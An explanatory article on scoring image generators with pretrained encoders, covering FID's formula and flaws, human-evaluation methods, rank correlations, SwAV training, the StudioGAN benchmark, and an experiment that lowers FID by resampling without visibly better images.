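# Self-supervised and CLIP features for scoring image generators against human judgement

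## How a pretrained network turns two sets of images into a score

Image generators are machine-learning models that produce new pictures after training on existing ones. Researchers usually rank them with an automatic score. They take large batches of generated and real images, use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, and measure how far apart the two batches of numbers are. The best-known score is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which dates from 2017. Its numbers come from Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, November 2026) still describes FID as arguably the most widely used measure in the field.

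FID often disagrees with human judgement, and the suspected cause is usually Inception-V3. Training a network to tell dog breeds apart would not obviously make it sensitive to what makes a human face look wrong. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed replacing it with other networks, mainly SwAV, CLIP and DINOv2, none of which learned from ImageNet's category labels. Experiments are needed to show whether these networks bring the score closer to human opinion, and the reliability of the results depends on how well the experiments measure that opinion.

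Most of the generators in these experiments are generative adversarial networks (GANs) or diffusion models. A GAN is trained against a second network that learns to tell its images from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. Researchers want both kinds of generator to have high fidelity and high diversity. Fidelity is how realistic the individual images are, and diversity is how much of the variety in real images the whole set covers. A generator that produces the same flawless portrait over and over has high fidelity but almost no diversity.

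### From pictures to a distance

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-step design that most such scores share. First, a network called the encoder turns each image into a compact description, its feature vector. Then a distance is computed between the real and generated sets of vectors. The space these vectors lie in is called the feature space.

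To compute FID, software resizes each image to 299 × 299 pixels and passes it through Inception-V3. Late in the network, the image is represented as 2,048 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. Each grid shows how strongly one learned pattern occurs in each part of the image. Averaging each grid gives a feature vector with 2,048 entries. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) points out that only one linear layer separates these entries from the network's scores for the ImageNet categories.

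The next step reduces each set of vectors to a mean and a covariance. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, the paper that introduced FID, computed these from the whole training set on the real side and from 50,000 images on the generated side. Fifty thousand has remained the custom. The score is then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

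Here μ₁ is the mean feature vector of the real images and μ₂ that of the generated images, so the first term is the squared straight-line distance between the two means. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the real and generated features. Each is a 2,048 × 2,048 table with the variance of each feature on its diagonal. The other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. The exponent 1/2 means a matrix square root, and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two covariance matrices are identical, the second term is zero.

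The formula is the squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussians, the bell-shaped distributions that a mean and a covariance fully determine. Real features need not follow a Gaussian. Heusel and colleagues used only the mean and covariance for practical reasons, and the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so choosing it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two quantities.

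With a single feature in place of 2,048, the formula shrinks to something one can work out by hand:

FD = (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)²

Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the real images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 over the generated ones. The distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Suppose a second encoder produces the same feature multiplied by two. The means become 0 and 2, the standard deviations 2 and 4, and the distance 4 + 4 = 8. The distance has changed only because the feature's unit has, since the images and the information the feature gives about them are the same.

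Scores from different encoders are not directly comparable. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored one GAN, StyleGAN2, in several feature spaces. For its faces, they obtained an FID of 5.30, against 1.42 with SwAV features and 2.76 with CLIP features. For its outdoor and indoor scenes, the corresponding values were 12.96, 3.12 and 16.35, so the CLIP value was below FID for faces but above it for scenes. Scores can also differ between versions of one encoder. *GPIC* (2026), which presents a large collection of freely licensed images, tests DINOv2 networks of four sizes, with and without added register tokens. The size of the distance depended on the version, although the versions broadly agreed as evaluators.

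One remedy is to compare generated images with real ones in the same feature space. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) divides the Fréchet distance of the generated images by that of real validation images, which are photographs from the dataset but outside its training set. A ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the reference as real photographs are. By FID alone, the strongest generators already appear to have ratios below 1, which is hard to reconcile with how their images look. In a wider range of feature spaces, their ratios remain well above 1.

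Any encoder can replace Inception-V3 in this calculation. Classifiers such as Inception-V3 learn from labels and may discard information that does not help predict them. SwAV learns without labels, by assigning two views of an image to the same cluster. CLIP learns to match images to their captions. DINOv2 learns without labels or captions, by self-distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. The Fréchet distance in these feature spaces is called FD-SwAV, FD-CLIP or FD-DINOv2. Some researchers also replace the distance, for instance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which does not assume that the features are Gaussian.

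Even with the same encoder and formula, small choices change the score. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues held the face generator fixed and varied the number of images. Its FID was 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, 8.31 with 10,000 of each, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. A covariance matrix of this size has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and estimating them from few images introduces errors that increase the measured distance between the two Gaussians. The programming libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch also supply Inception-V3 with different weights, and switching from the first to the second improved the same generator's FID by 30 per cent, from 5.30 to 3.69, with no improvement in the images.

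Even real photographs can have an FID above zero. Vashist and colleagues scored random subsets of ImageNet's training images as if a generator had made them. The FID against the full set of 1.2 million images was 4.13 for a subset of 10,000, 1.37 for 30,000, and 0.85 for 50,000. These scores would be very strong for a generator, yet the smallest subset contains less than one per cent of the full set. They therefore warn that a low FID does not prove broad coverage.

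### What a single number leaves out

The Fréchet distance compares only the mean and covariance of the two sets, so it misses any difference that leaves both unchanged. With one feature again, suppose half the real images have the value −1 and the other half the value 1, while the generated images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The real images have the same mean and standard deviation, so the distance is zero even though the distributions have different shapes. Vashist and colleagues built a two-dimensional case from the corner points of two different pentagons, also with a Fréchet distance of zero. These cases are constructed, and a more common problem in practice is that the score combines fidelity and diversity, so a middling value may mean blurred images, missing variety or some of both.

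*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) measures fidelity and diversity separately. The method draws a sphere around the feature vector of each real image, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour among the real images. Together, the spheres mark out the region of feature space that real images occupy. Precision, a proxy for fidelity, is the share of generated images that fall inside this region. Recall, a proxy for diversity, is the share of real images that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the generated images.

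The method revealed differences that FID had hidden among four StyleGAN configurations trained on faces. One configuration produced good faces with somewhat reduced variety. Another kept the variety, but nearly all its images were broken. The two had clearly different precision but almost the same FID, even though it is hard to think of a use for which anyone would choose the broken faces.

Precision and recall can miss visible damage because the spheres can be large and an image counts in full as soon as it falls inside one. Vashist and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to 5,000 photographs until the damage was plain to see, but precision and recall in the DINOv2 feature space stayed at 1.00 throughout. High precision is therefore weak evidence that people would find the images realistic, and finding out requires asking them.

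### How researchers measure human judgement

The most direct test is to show people an image and ask whether it is real or generated. The human error rate is the share of images they misjudge, and a rate of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Stein and colleagues chose this test because people's judgements can serve as the ground truth for realism. It is far less clear that they can for diversity, because nobody can tell from a few dozen pictures how much of a million-image collection a generator covers.

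Asking raters a narrower question can help. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), raters compared the output of two models side by side for diversity in a stated attribute. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 in every case (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is agreement by chance). The two models were then ranked using a binomial test, which gives the probability that one model would win so many comparisons by luck.

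In a preference vote, a person sees two or more generated images and picks the best one. Researchers often use the Elo system from chess to combine many votes into one ranking. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) gives a typical set-up, in which ten annotators with scientific or technical backgrounds voted on pairs of diagrams over 500 samples. Every model starts with 1,500 points. After each vote, the winning model takes up to 32 points from the losing one. It takes 16 if the two had equal totals, and more if its own total was lower.

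Votes are quick to give and tend to be consistent, but they are relative. Otani, Togashi and colleagues observe in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) that an image may win because it is good or because its rival is bad. The ranking also becomes outdated when the rivals do. They preferred ratings on a five-point scale. The average of many such ratings is a mean opinion score, which can in principle be compared with scores from other years. *APEX* (2026) proposes a new distance between image sets and tests it against such scores. It groups images from ten generators by generator and rating level, measures each group's distance from real photographs, and correlates that distance with the group's mean opinion score.

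For specialist images, who judges them matters more than what the judges are asked. In *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, Borji (2021) gives the example of chest X-rays that are supposed to show pneumonia, which only a doctor, not a crowd worker, can check.

Human ratings are less reliable than the phrase "ground truth" suggests. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation and found that only 20 included any human evaluation. Of those 20, four disclosed how many people rated each sample, and none reported how far the raters agreed. In their own trial, agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.18 for a general question about image quality. It rose to 0.39 when they asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real and labelled the answers more precisely. A stable ranking of competing models required more than 500 samples per model, while many papers used fewer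 than 100. Part of any disagreement between a metric and human judgement may therefore come from flaws in the human evaluation.

### What a correlation over a handful of models can show

Suppose that several generators each have a Fréchet distance and a human score. Two statistics describe how well the columns agree. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 to 1. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, uses only the order of the models:

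ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank in one column and its rank in the other. The sign needs attention. A low FID is good and a high human error rate is good, so perfect agreement between them is −1, though it is 1 if both columns count upwards. A p-value usually accompanies the correlation. It is the probability that two unrelated columns would show a correlation at least this strong by luck.

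Stein and colleagues count a correlation as strong if r is at least 0.5 in size and p is at most 0.05. The threshold for r is lenient, since at r = 0.5 a straight line accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the human scores. The threshold for p is hard to meet with few models. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a metric unrelated to the human scores has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human ranking and the same chance of exactly reversing it. The two-sided p-value for a perfect ranking is therefore 1 in 12, or about 0.083, so no result with four models can be significant on that test. With six models, the rank correlation ρ must reach about 0.89 to be significant.

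Machine translation researchers faced this problem earlier, and their lessons apply here. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the correlations researchers had used to choose among automatic translation metrics. For 22 English–German systems, one metric had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human scores. Without two outlying systems, the correlation was −0.01, so the metric could identify a terrible system but was useless for comparing the rest. Correlations over small sets of systems were also erratic. For German–English, the word-overlap score BLEU had a correlation of 1 with human scores over the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 over the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Rank correlation is less sensitive to outliers, but it penalises a metric for swapping two systems that people could hardly tell apart.

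This could mislead in a test of encoders, because if one generator is old and plainly bad, every encoder will rank it last and get a fairly high r.

Noise in the human scores lowers a metric's correlation with them. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that, for text, even a metric that matched the true average opinion exactly would correlate at less than 1 with a measured average, because the measurement contains error. A second round of data collection could also produce a different correlation. A gap of a few hundredths between two encoders' correlations over ten generators is therefore no reason to prefer one of them.

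### The claim of 2017 and the test of 2019

Heusel and colleagues wrote that FID was consistent with human judgement. As evidence, they damaged CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, in six ways: random noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, black and white specks, and unrelated ImageNet pictures mixed into the set. They applied each kind of damage at several strengths, and FID rose with the strength every time. The Inception Score, the previous standard measure, fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction.

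This was an advance over the Inception Score. People would obviously judge a face to be worse with larger black rectangles on it, so the experiments do show agreement with people in a limited sense. They do not show that FID ranks generators with different kinds of flaws in the order that people would. The stronger reading spread anyway. Borji's survey cites the 2017 paper to support the claim that such scores correlate well with human evaluations, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite it, among other papers, for a reasonable correlation with human judgements of fidelity.

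In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) asked people to tell real images from generated ones. Their benchmark has two versions. In the first, each image appears for between a tenth of a second and one second, and the exposure gets shorter as the viewer answers correctly and longer after mistakes. The score is the shortest exposure at which people can still tell real from generated. The second version has no time limit. Each person classifies 50 real and 50 generated images, knowing that the split is even. The score is the error rate over both kinds of image.

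Thirty people judged each generator. To qualify, they had to classify at least 65 per cent of both real and generated images correctly in a trial round. They then earned two cents for each correct answer, or about 12 dollars an hour. One evaluation cost about 60 dollars without the time limit and 360 with it, and on faces the two versions ranked the generators in the same order.

Zhou and colleagues used six face-generating GANs for the comparison with FID. Four were trained on CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels and two on FFHQ, a newer set of portraits, at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

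| Generator | Training images | Human error rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated | CelebA | 50.7% | 131.7 |
| ProGAN | CelebA | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| StyleGAN, truncated | FFHQ | 27.6% | 13.8 |
| StyleGAN, not truncated | FFHQ | 19.0% | 4.4 |
| BEGAN | CelebA | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP | CelebA | 3.8% | 43.6 |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is −0.029 (p = 0.96), where −1 would be perfect agreement. For these six generators, the FID ranking was practically unrelated to which images fooled people.

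The figure is striking but fragile, because it pools two datasets and depends heavily on one generator. The truncated StyleGAN on CelebA fooled people half the time but had by far the worst FID. Without it, the other five generators give a rank correlation of −0.8, which would look like good agreement, though with five models only a perfect ordering passes the usual threshold for significance. The six generators showed that agreement with people could not be taken for granted, but they were too few to rule it out.

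Truncation affects the two columns differently. It confines a generator to its more typical outputs, which makes the pictures better but more alike. People who judge one face at a time notice the better pictures but have little chance to notice the missing variety, while FID rises as variety is lost. On FFHQ, truncation raised the human error rate from 19.0 to 27.6 per cent and worsened FID from 4.4 to 13.8. Both results are correct, because the error rate measures fidelity and FID measures fidelity and diversity together. Truncation can hardly be the whole explanation for the value of 131.7 on CelebA, which is far larger than the increase truncation caused on FFHQ.

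Zhou and colleagues also tested images other than faces. For four GANs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, the published scores give a rank correlation of −0.8 between FID and human error rate. (The paper's text gives 0.6 for FID and −0.8 for precision, apparently because the two results were swapped.) Across five ImageNet categories and three GAN set-ups, the correlation was −0.282, a weak relation in the right direction, even though Inception-V3 was trained on this kind of image. Within the two versions of BigGAN, the strongest generator in that group, it was only −0.067. Zhou and colleagues concluded that how well such metrics match human judgement depends on the generator and the task.

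## SwAV features for ranking GANs outside ImageNet

Much GAN research concerns portraits and interiors, while ImageNet's categories are mostly animals and objects. *On Self-Supervised Image Representations for GAN Evaluation* (Morozov, Voynov and Babenko, 2021) argued that ImageNet classifiers are a poor basis for comparing generators of portraits and interiors, and that researchers should use encoders that learn without labels. SwAV is the encoder of this kind that later GAN benchmarks adopted.

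### How SwAV learns

In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) start from an assumption common to many label-free methods: two altered versions of one photograph, called views, still show the same thing, so a good encoder should describe them alike. But an encoder trained only for this could describe every image identically, which would be useless. Earlier "contrastive" methods avoid this by pushing the descriptions of different images apart, which takes a very large number of pairwise comparisons. SwAV instead compares images with a set of clusters.

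The network turns each view into a vector z and scales it to length one. During training it also learns K further vectors of the same length, the prototypes c₁ to c_K, each standing for one cluster. Caron and colleagues used about 3,000. The dot product of z with a prototype measures how similar the two are, and a softmax converts these similarities into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z·c_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z·c_j / τ)

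The constant τ sets how strongly the probabilities concentrate on the most similar prototype.

The target for these probabilities is the view's code q, a second set of weights over the prototypes. SwAV computes the codes for a whole batch of images together and requires every prototype to receive an equal share of the batch. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021) explains that the equal split prevents the useless solution of mapping every image to one prototype.

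For example, in a batch of two images with two prototypes, the exponentiated similarities to prototypes 1 and 2 might be in the ratio 8 to 1 for image A and 2 to 1 for image B. Without the condition, both images would go mainly to prototype 1. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm alternately rescales the rows and columns of the table of similarities until each image and each prototype has a total weight of 1. Image A ends with 2/3 of its weight on prototype 1 and 1/3 on prototype 2. Image B ends with the reverse, because its preference for prototype 1 was weaker. In practice, three rounds of rescaling are enough. Caron and colleagues kept the fractional weights because rounding each code to a single cluster gave worse results when they computed codes batch by batch.

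The last step is the swap that gives SwAV its name. If z_t and z_s are the vectors of the two views and q_t and q_s their codes, the training loss is

L = ℓ(z_t, q_s) + ℓ(z_s, q_t), where ℓ(z, q) = −Σ_k q_k log p_k

The network has to predict the code of one view from the vector of the other. Suppose one view of image A has the code (2/3, 1/3). If the network assigns the other view probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, that half of the loss is 0.64, the lowest value possible for this code. With probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, it is 0.87. Training adjusts the network and the prototypes together to reduce the loss.

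Caron and colleagues also added several small, low-resolution crops to the two full-sized views. They computed codes only for the full-sized views and trained the network to predict a larger view's cluster from a small crop. This extra task raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points across several self-supervised methods.

### What the features keep and ignore

The choice of views largely determines what the features leave out. Caron and colleagues write that the image transformations define the invariances in the features, meaning the changes to an image that leave its features roughly the same. If a close-up of a dog's ear and a picture of the whole dog must be assigned to the same cluster, training favours features that identify the dog over features that record where it stands in the frame or how large it appears.

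Self-supervised methods like SwAV commonly also shift the colours of the views and blur them at random, which makes the features less sensitive to these changes. This helps with recognising objects, but an evaluator of generated images may want to detect a colour cast or a loss of sharpness. The insensitivity is only partial, because the training loss applies to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, while evaluators usually take their features from the layer before it.

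Caron and colleagues trained SwAV's main network, a ResNet-50, on ImageNet photographs without the labels. Its features still separate the ImageNet categories well. A linear classifier on the frozen network reached 75.3 per cent accuracy, against 76.5 per cent for the same architecture trained with labels. A difference between FID and FD-SwAV may come from the missing labels, the different architecture or the different treatment of images in training, but it cannot come from SwAV having seen a broader range of photographs.

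### The argument against classifier features

Morozov and colleagues objected that most GAN papers still used ImageNet classifiers to compute FID, precision and recall, although researchers had long criticised using these classifiers on other kinds of image. They considered self-supervised features more universal descriptions of natural images because they transfer better, meaning that features learned on one set of images work better for new tasks on another. The SwAV results fit this premise because Caron and colleagues found that SwAV features beat those of the label-trained network on every transfer task they considered.

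It is less certain that features which transfer well will also evaluate generators well. Features that work for many tasks have probably discarded less information about an image, which is a reason to prefer them for portraits. But the usual transfer tasks reward a network for recognising an object despite poor image quality, while a metric for generators has to be sensitive to that quality. Good transfer therefore makes SwAV a plausible candidate, but only a comparison with human judgements can show whether it ranks generators well.

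Morozov and colleagues compared recent GANs on the common non-ImageNet datasets. They concluded that self-supervised features give a "more reasonable ranking" by Fréchet distance, precision and recall, and that rankings from classifier features can often mislead. Calling a ranking reasonable requires a prior view of the right order, which could come from looking at samples, knowing which GAN is newer, or running a controlled study with many raters. These sources differ greatly in how strong they are as evidence. The paper's abstract doesn't report a correlation, an error rate or a number of raters to support the conclusion.

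Kang, Shin and Park (2022), in *StudioGAN*, credit Morozov and colleagues with showing that SwAV-based scores are more consistent with human evaluation, but they give no number either. The phrase "more reasonable" is best read as the researchers' own judgement of the rankings, not as a measured rate of agreement. Stein and colleagues later ran a large test with human observers and found SwAV "sub-optimal".

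### Fewer images, and less dependence on resizing

A second claimed advantage, the need for fewer images, is easier to check. FID comes out too high on small samples, and Borji reports that Morozov and colleagues found that self-supervised features often reduce the number of images needed.

Kang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with BigGAN, a GAN that generates images of a requested category. They compared 50,000 real images with increasingly large samples of generated ones and divided each distance by the distance for 50,000 generated images. The closer this ratio is to 1 for a small sample, the fewer images the encoder needs. Inception-V3 was the least efficient. SwAV, DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and Swin-T (a newer network trained for image recognition) all did better.

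However, an encoder can look efficient by this ratio partly because it places BigGAN's images far from real photographs. Sampling error adds to the distance, and the same error is a smaller percentage of a larger distance. Kang and colleagues also ran a test without a generator, measuring the distance between the full set of real images and subsets of it. DINO did poorly on this test, and they suspected this was because its features capture the layout of a scene. They settled on SwAV and Swin-T as good additions to Inception-V3.

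FD-SwAV is also less sensitive than FID to how images are resized before encoding. For ADM-G, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, switching from bilinear to Lanczos resizing raised FID from 4.48 to 5.16 (15 per cent) and FD-SwAV from 1.54 to 1.62 (5 per cent). With Swin-T features, the same switch raised BigGAN's distance from 19.15 to 30.36, and the choice of resizing method often changed the order of the models. FD-SwAV's lower sensitivity makes its scores easier to reproduce, though they can still rank the generators wrongly.

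### The StudioGAN benchmark

Published GAN scores are hard to compare because research groups prepare images, train models and evaluate them differently. Kang and colleagues implemented 30 GANs in one software library, trained representative ones under the same protocol and scored them with Inception-V3, SwAV and Swin-T. The generators all predate 2023, so the rankings are outdated, but they show how much a GAN's rank can depend on the encoder.

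The clearest changes appear on Baby-ImageNet, a 64 × 64 pixel subset of ImageNet images that are easy to classify. The table gives the Fréchet distance in each feature space, with the rank in brackets.

| Generator | FID (Inception-V3) | FD-SwAV | FD with Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 18.64 (1) | 4.41 (4) | 36.66 (2) |
| ReACGAN | 19.75 (2) | 4.11 (2) | 34.98 (1) |
| StyleGAN2 | 22.21 (3) | 3.42 (1) | 50.31 (4) |
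| ContraGAN | 24.67 (4) | 4.40 (3) | 42.04 (3) |
| SNGAN | 36.31 (5) | 5.79 (5) | 71.20 (5) |
| SAGAN | 42.10 (6) | 6.42 (6) | 71.69 (6) |
| StyleGAN3-t | 102.24 (7) | 11.59 (7) | 172.08 (7) |

Switching from FID to FD-SwAV moves StyleGAN2 from third to first and BigGAN from first to fourth, although BigGAN and ContraGAN are practically tied. The two metrics have a rank correlation of 0.75 over all seven models but −0.4 among the best four. The overall agreement comes from the three weakest models, which have the same ranks under every encoder.

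The same pattern appears on two subsets with harder images. StyleGAN2 has the lowest FD-SwAV on both, and BigGAN has the highest of the four leading models.

Kang and colleagues accepted the SwAV ranking, citing Morozov and colleagues' result as their reason for believing that the StyleGAN models produce more realistic images. Their own measurements suggest that greater variety could instead explain StyleGAN2's lower FD-SwAV. On Baby-ImageNet, StyleGAN2's precision in the SwAV feature space is slightly below BigGAN's (0.85 against 0.88), and its recall is higher (0.11 against 0.04). The pattern is the same on the two harder subsets. Elsewhere in the paper, they also describe StyleGAN2's images as more diverse than BigGAN's but of lower quality.

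Swin-T ranks StyleGAN2 fourth on Baby-ImageNet, one place lower than Inception-V3 does, so the two recognition networks' rankings of this model are closer to each other than to SwAV's. That fits the idea that training with labels affects the ranking. It does not show which ranking is better, because the benchmark uses no human raters.

On the full ImageNet collection at 128 × 128 pixels, ReACGAN ranked first of six models by both FID (15.65) and FD-SwAV (4.32), and BigGAN ranked second by both. StyleGAN2 again ranked higher with SwAV features, rising from fifth by FID to third by FD-SwAV. Kang and colleagues also scored eight published generators at 256 × 256 pixels, including diffusion models. StyleGAN-XL, a later GAN, ranked first by both metrics, and ADM-G rose from fourth by FID to second by FD-SwAV.

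These comparisons say little about the claim that Morozov and colleagues made, which concerned images outside ImageNet. For FFHQ portraits, the benchmark table has only one generator, so there is nothing to rank. The best remaining test is AFHQv2, a set of animal faces, and even this is close to ImageNet, which has over a hundred categories of dog. Four models competed there, three of them trained with ADA, a technique for small datasets:

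| Generator | FID | FD-SwAV |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3-t with ADA | 4.53 | 1.41 |
| StyleGAN3-r with ADA | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| StyleGAN2 with ADA | 4.75 | 1.45 |
| StyleGAN2 | 6.08 | 1.93 |

FID and FD-SwAV agree on the first and last places but swap the middle two models. The swap is doubtful, because in a separate check of how well their library reproduces published results, Kang and colleagues report an FID of 4.58 for StyleGAN2 with ADA and 4.68 for StyleGAN3-r with ADA, the same order as FD-SwAV. Changing the encoder therefore made no reliable difference to the ranking on the set of photographs in the benchmark that comes closest to testing the claim.

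### Precision, recall and the requested category

Switching from Inception-V3 to SwAV features changes precision and recall more than it changes the Fréchet distance. On full ImageNet, precision with Inception-V3 is 0.56 for SNGAN, 0.66 for BigGAN and 0.77 for ReACGAN. With SwAV it is 0.94 for all three, so it no longer distinguishes them. Recall falls close to zero for every model, and the ranking changes. SNGAN has the highest recall with Inception-V3, at 0.67, but only 0.06 with SwAV, where BigGAN has the highest at 0.15.

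A related measure, density, suggests why. It counts how many of the spheres around real images contain each generated image, and averages about 1 if the two sets have the same distribution. For these three models, density is between 2.7 and 3.2 in SwAV feature space. The generated images apparently cluster where the spheres of many real images overlap. They easily count as realistic there, but their own spheres are too small to reach most of the real images. FD-SwAV can still be informative when SwAV precision is not, so evidence for one does not support using the other.

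Changing the encoder also does not fix a fault of whole-set comparisons, which pool all the images and ignore the category each one was supposed to show. On Baby-ImageNet, the Inception-V3 classifier recognised the requested category in 53.65 per cent of BigGAN's images but only 4.44 per cent of ContraGAN's, yet their FD-SwAV values are almost equal, at 4.41 and 4.40. When Kang and colleagues computed the distance for each category and averaged the results, BigGAN had 9.08 and ContraGAN 21.53.

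## Lowering FID without improving the images

The StudioGAN benchmark showed that a GAN's rank can depend on the encoder, but it had no human raters to show which ranking was better. Another way to test a score is to keep the generator fixed, improve the score as much as possible, and see whether the images change too. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes* (2022), Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did this with FID, using FD-SwAV and FD-CLIP as checks. They cut FID on faces by two thirds, but the images looked about the same.

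### The parts of a portrait that affect FID

They began by mapping which regions of an image influence FID, using an adapted version of Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions behind a classifier's decision. Because FID has no value for a single image, they computed the mean and covariance of 49,999 generated images in advance, added one more image, and measured how it affected the score.

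For each of the 2,048 grids that Inception-V3 produces for the added image, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues calculated how strongly FID responds to a small change in each of the 64 numbers, and averaged the squares:

α_k = (1/64) Σ_ij (∂FID/∂A^k_ij)²

Here A^k_ij is the number in row i and column j of grid k. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the grids, Σ_k α_k A^k, enlarged to the size of the image. Since FID uses only the average of each grid, changing a number in a grid by a given amount has the same effect on FID at all 64 positions. The weights therefore reflect only how strongly each pattern affects FID, and the locations in the heatmap come from the grids. A bright area may raise or lower FID.

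In heatmaps of portraits from a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, the bright areas were typically outside the face. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so the classifier gives portraits some other label, usually an accessory such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. The bright areas matched where the object in the top-ranked category would be, although the heatmap calculation doesn't use the predicted category. The average over 50,000 generated portraits still showed that FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face. Heatmaps of generated cats covered the animal much better, because ImageNet has several cat categories, but they also highlighted background objects such as washbasins.

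A heatmap only approximates how much each pixel affects FID, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues checked it by adding noise to either the more important or the less important half of the pixels. FID rose more when the noise was in the more important half. This supports the finding that seat belts and bow ties affect the score more than faces do, but it doesn't show that faces have no effect.

### Matching the categories

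If FID depends on categories like these, it should fall when generated images are chosen so that each category appears as often as it does in real photographs. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use the term "perceptual null space" for changes that affect FID without perceptibly altering the generated results.

Suppose, in a made-up example with one feature, that the classifier labels 10 per cent of the real portraits "seat belt" but only 5 per cent of the generated ones. Let the feature be 1 for those portraits and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.22, so the Fréchet distance is 0.05² + 0.08², or about 0.009. Making each generated seat-belt portrait 2.1 times as likely to be selected as each of the other generated portraits raises their share to 10 per cent, which brings the distance to zero without changing any image.

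In the simplest version of the experiment, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues matched only the top-1 class, the category ranked highest for each image. They counted how many of 50,000 real images fell into each class, then drew images from StyleGAN2 and kept each one unless its class already had as many as the real set. On FFHQ, this lowered FID by 11.3 per cent, from 5.30 to 4.70. FD-SwAV and FD-CLIP fell by only 0.7 per cent each.

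An 11 per cent reduction might reflect an improvement too small to see, so they looked for a much larger one. They generated 250,000 candidate images and gave each a weight w_i, equal at the start. The weighted mean of the generated features is

μ(w) = Σ_i w_i f_i / Σ_i w_i

where f_i is the feature vector of image i, and the covariance has the same weighting. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights, step by step, to make the FID between the real images and the weighted candidates as low as possible. This typically took about 100,000 steps. Finally, they used the weights as selection probabilities and drew 50,000 images, putting each image back after drawing it so that it could appear again. The generator and the individual images stayed the same throughout.

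The table shows the change in each score for the faces and for LSUN Places, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes. The ResNet-50 in the fourth column is another ImageNet classifier.

| Images | What was matched | FID | FD with ResNet-50 | FD-SwAV | FD-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | Top-1 class | −11.3% | −8.5% | −0.7% | −0.7% |
| FFHQ faces | All features | −66.4% | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
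| LSUN Places | Top-1 class | −9.3% | −10.5% | −3.2% | −1.1% |
| LSUN Places | All features | −72.3% | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |

On faces, full matching lowered FID from 5.30 to 1.78, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found no clear improvement in random samples. Such a gain from a new generator would count as a major breakthrough, and the improvement should be obvious in its images. The tenth of the images with the largest weights and the tenth with the smallest both contained realistic faces and visibly flawed ones, in roughly equal proportions, so the procedure had not simply discarded the flawed images.

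The procedure optimised FID, so any other score should fall by less. The ResNet-50 column is therefore the most useful control. SwAV has the same architecture and training photographs as this ResNet-50, but learned without labels. On faces, the distance fell by 37.0 per cent with ResNet-50 and 12.7 per cent with SwAV. Their training recipes differ in other ways too, but comparing them gives better evidence that the labels matter than comparing Inception-V3 with SwAV.

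Kynkäänniemi and colleagues allow that resampling may have improved the results in some minor way. FID measures the whole distribution, and a faithful imitation of a portrait collection should contain the right share of bow ties, which no one can judge from a single image. But recall, the usual proxy for diversity, fell from 0.46 to 0.40 on faces, perhaps partly because the final draw allowed repeats, so the resampled set did not cover more of the real variety by that measure. No panel of raters compared the sets before and after resampling, so the claim that they looked alike rests on the researchers' own inspection and on the other encoders.

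### Changing the distance did not help

The kernel Inception distance (KID) uses the same Inception-V3 features as FID but replaces the Fréchet distance with an MMD. On faces, KID fell by 87.5 per cent after the full matching, although the procedure optimised only FID. With a Gaussian kernel, which is sensitive to the whole shape of the distribution, the MMD fell by 88.1 per cent. These distances should be harder to lower without improving the images than one that compares only means and covariances, but both fell here because the problem was in the features.

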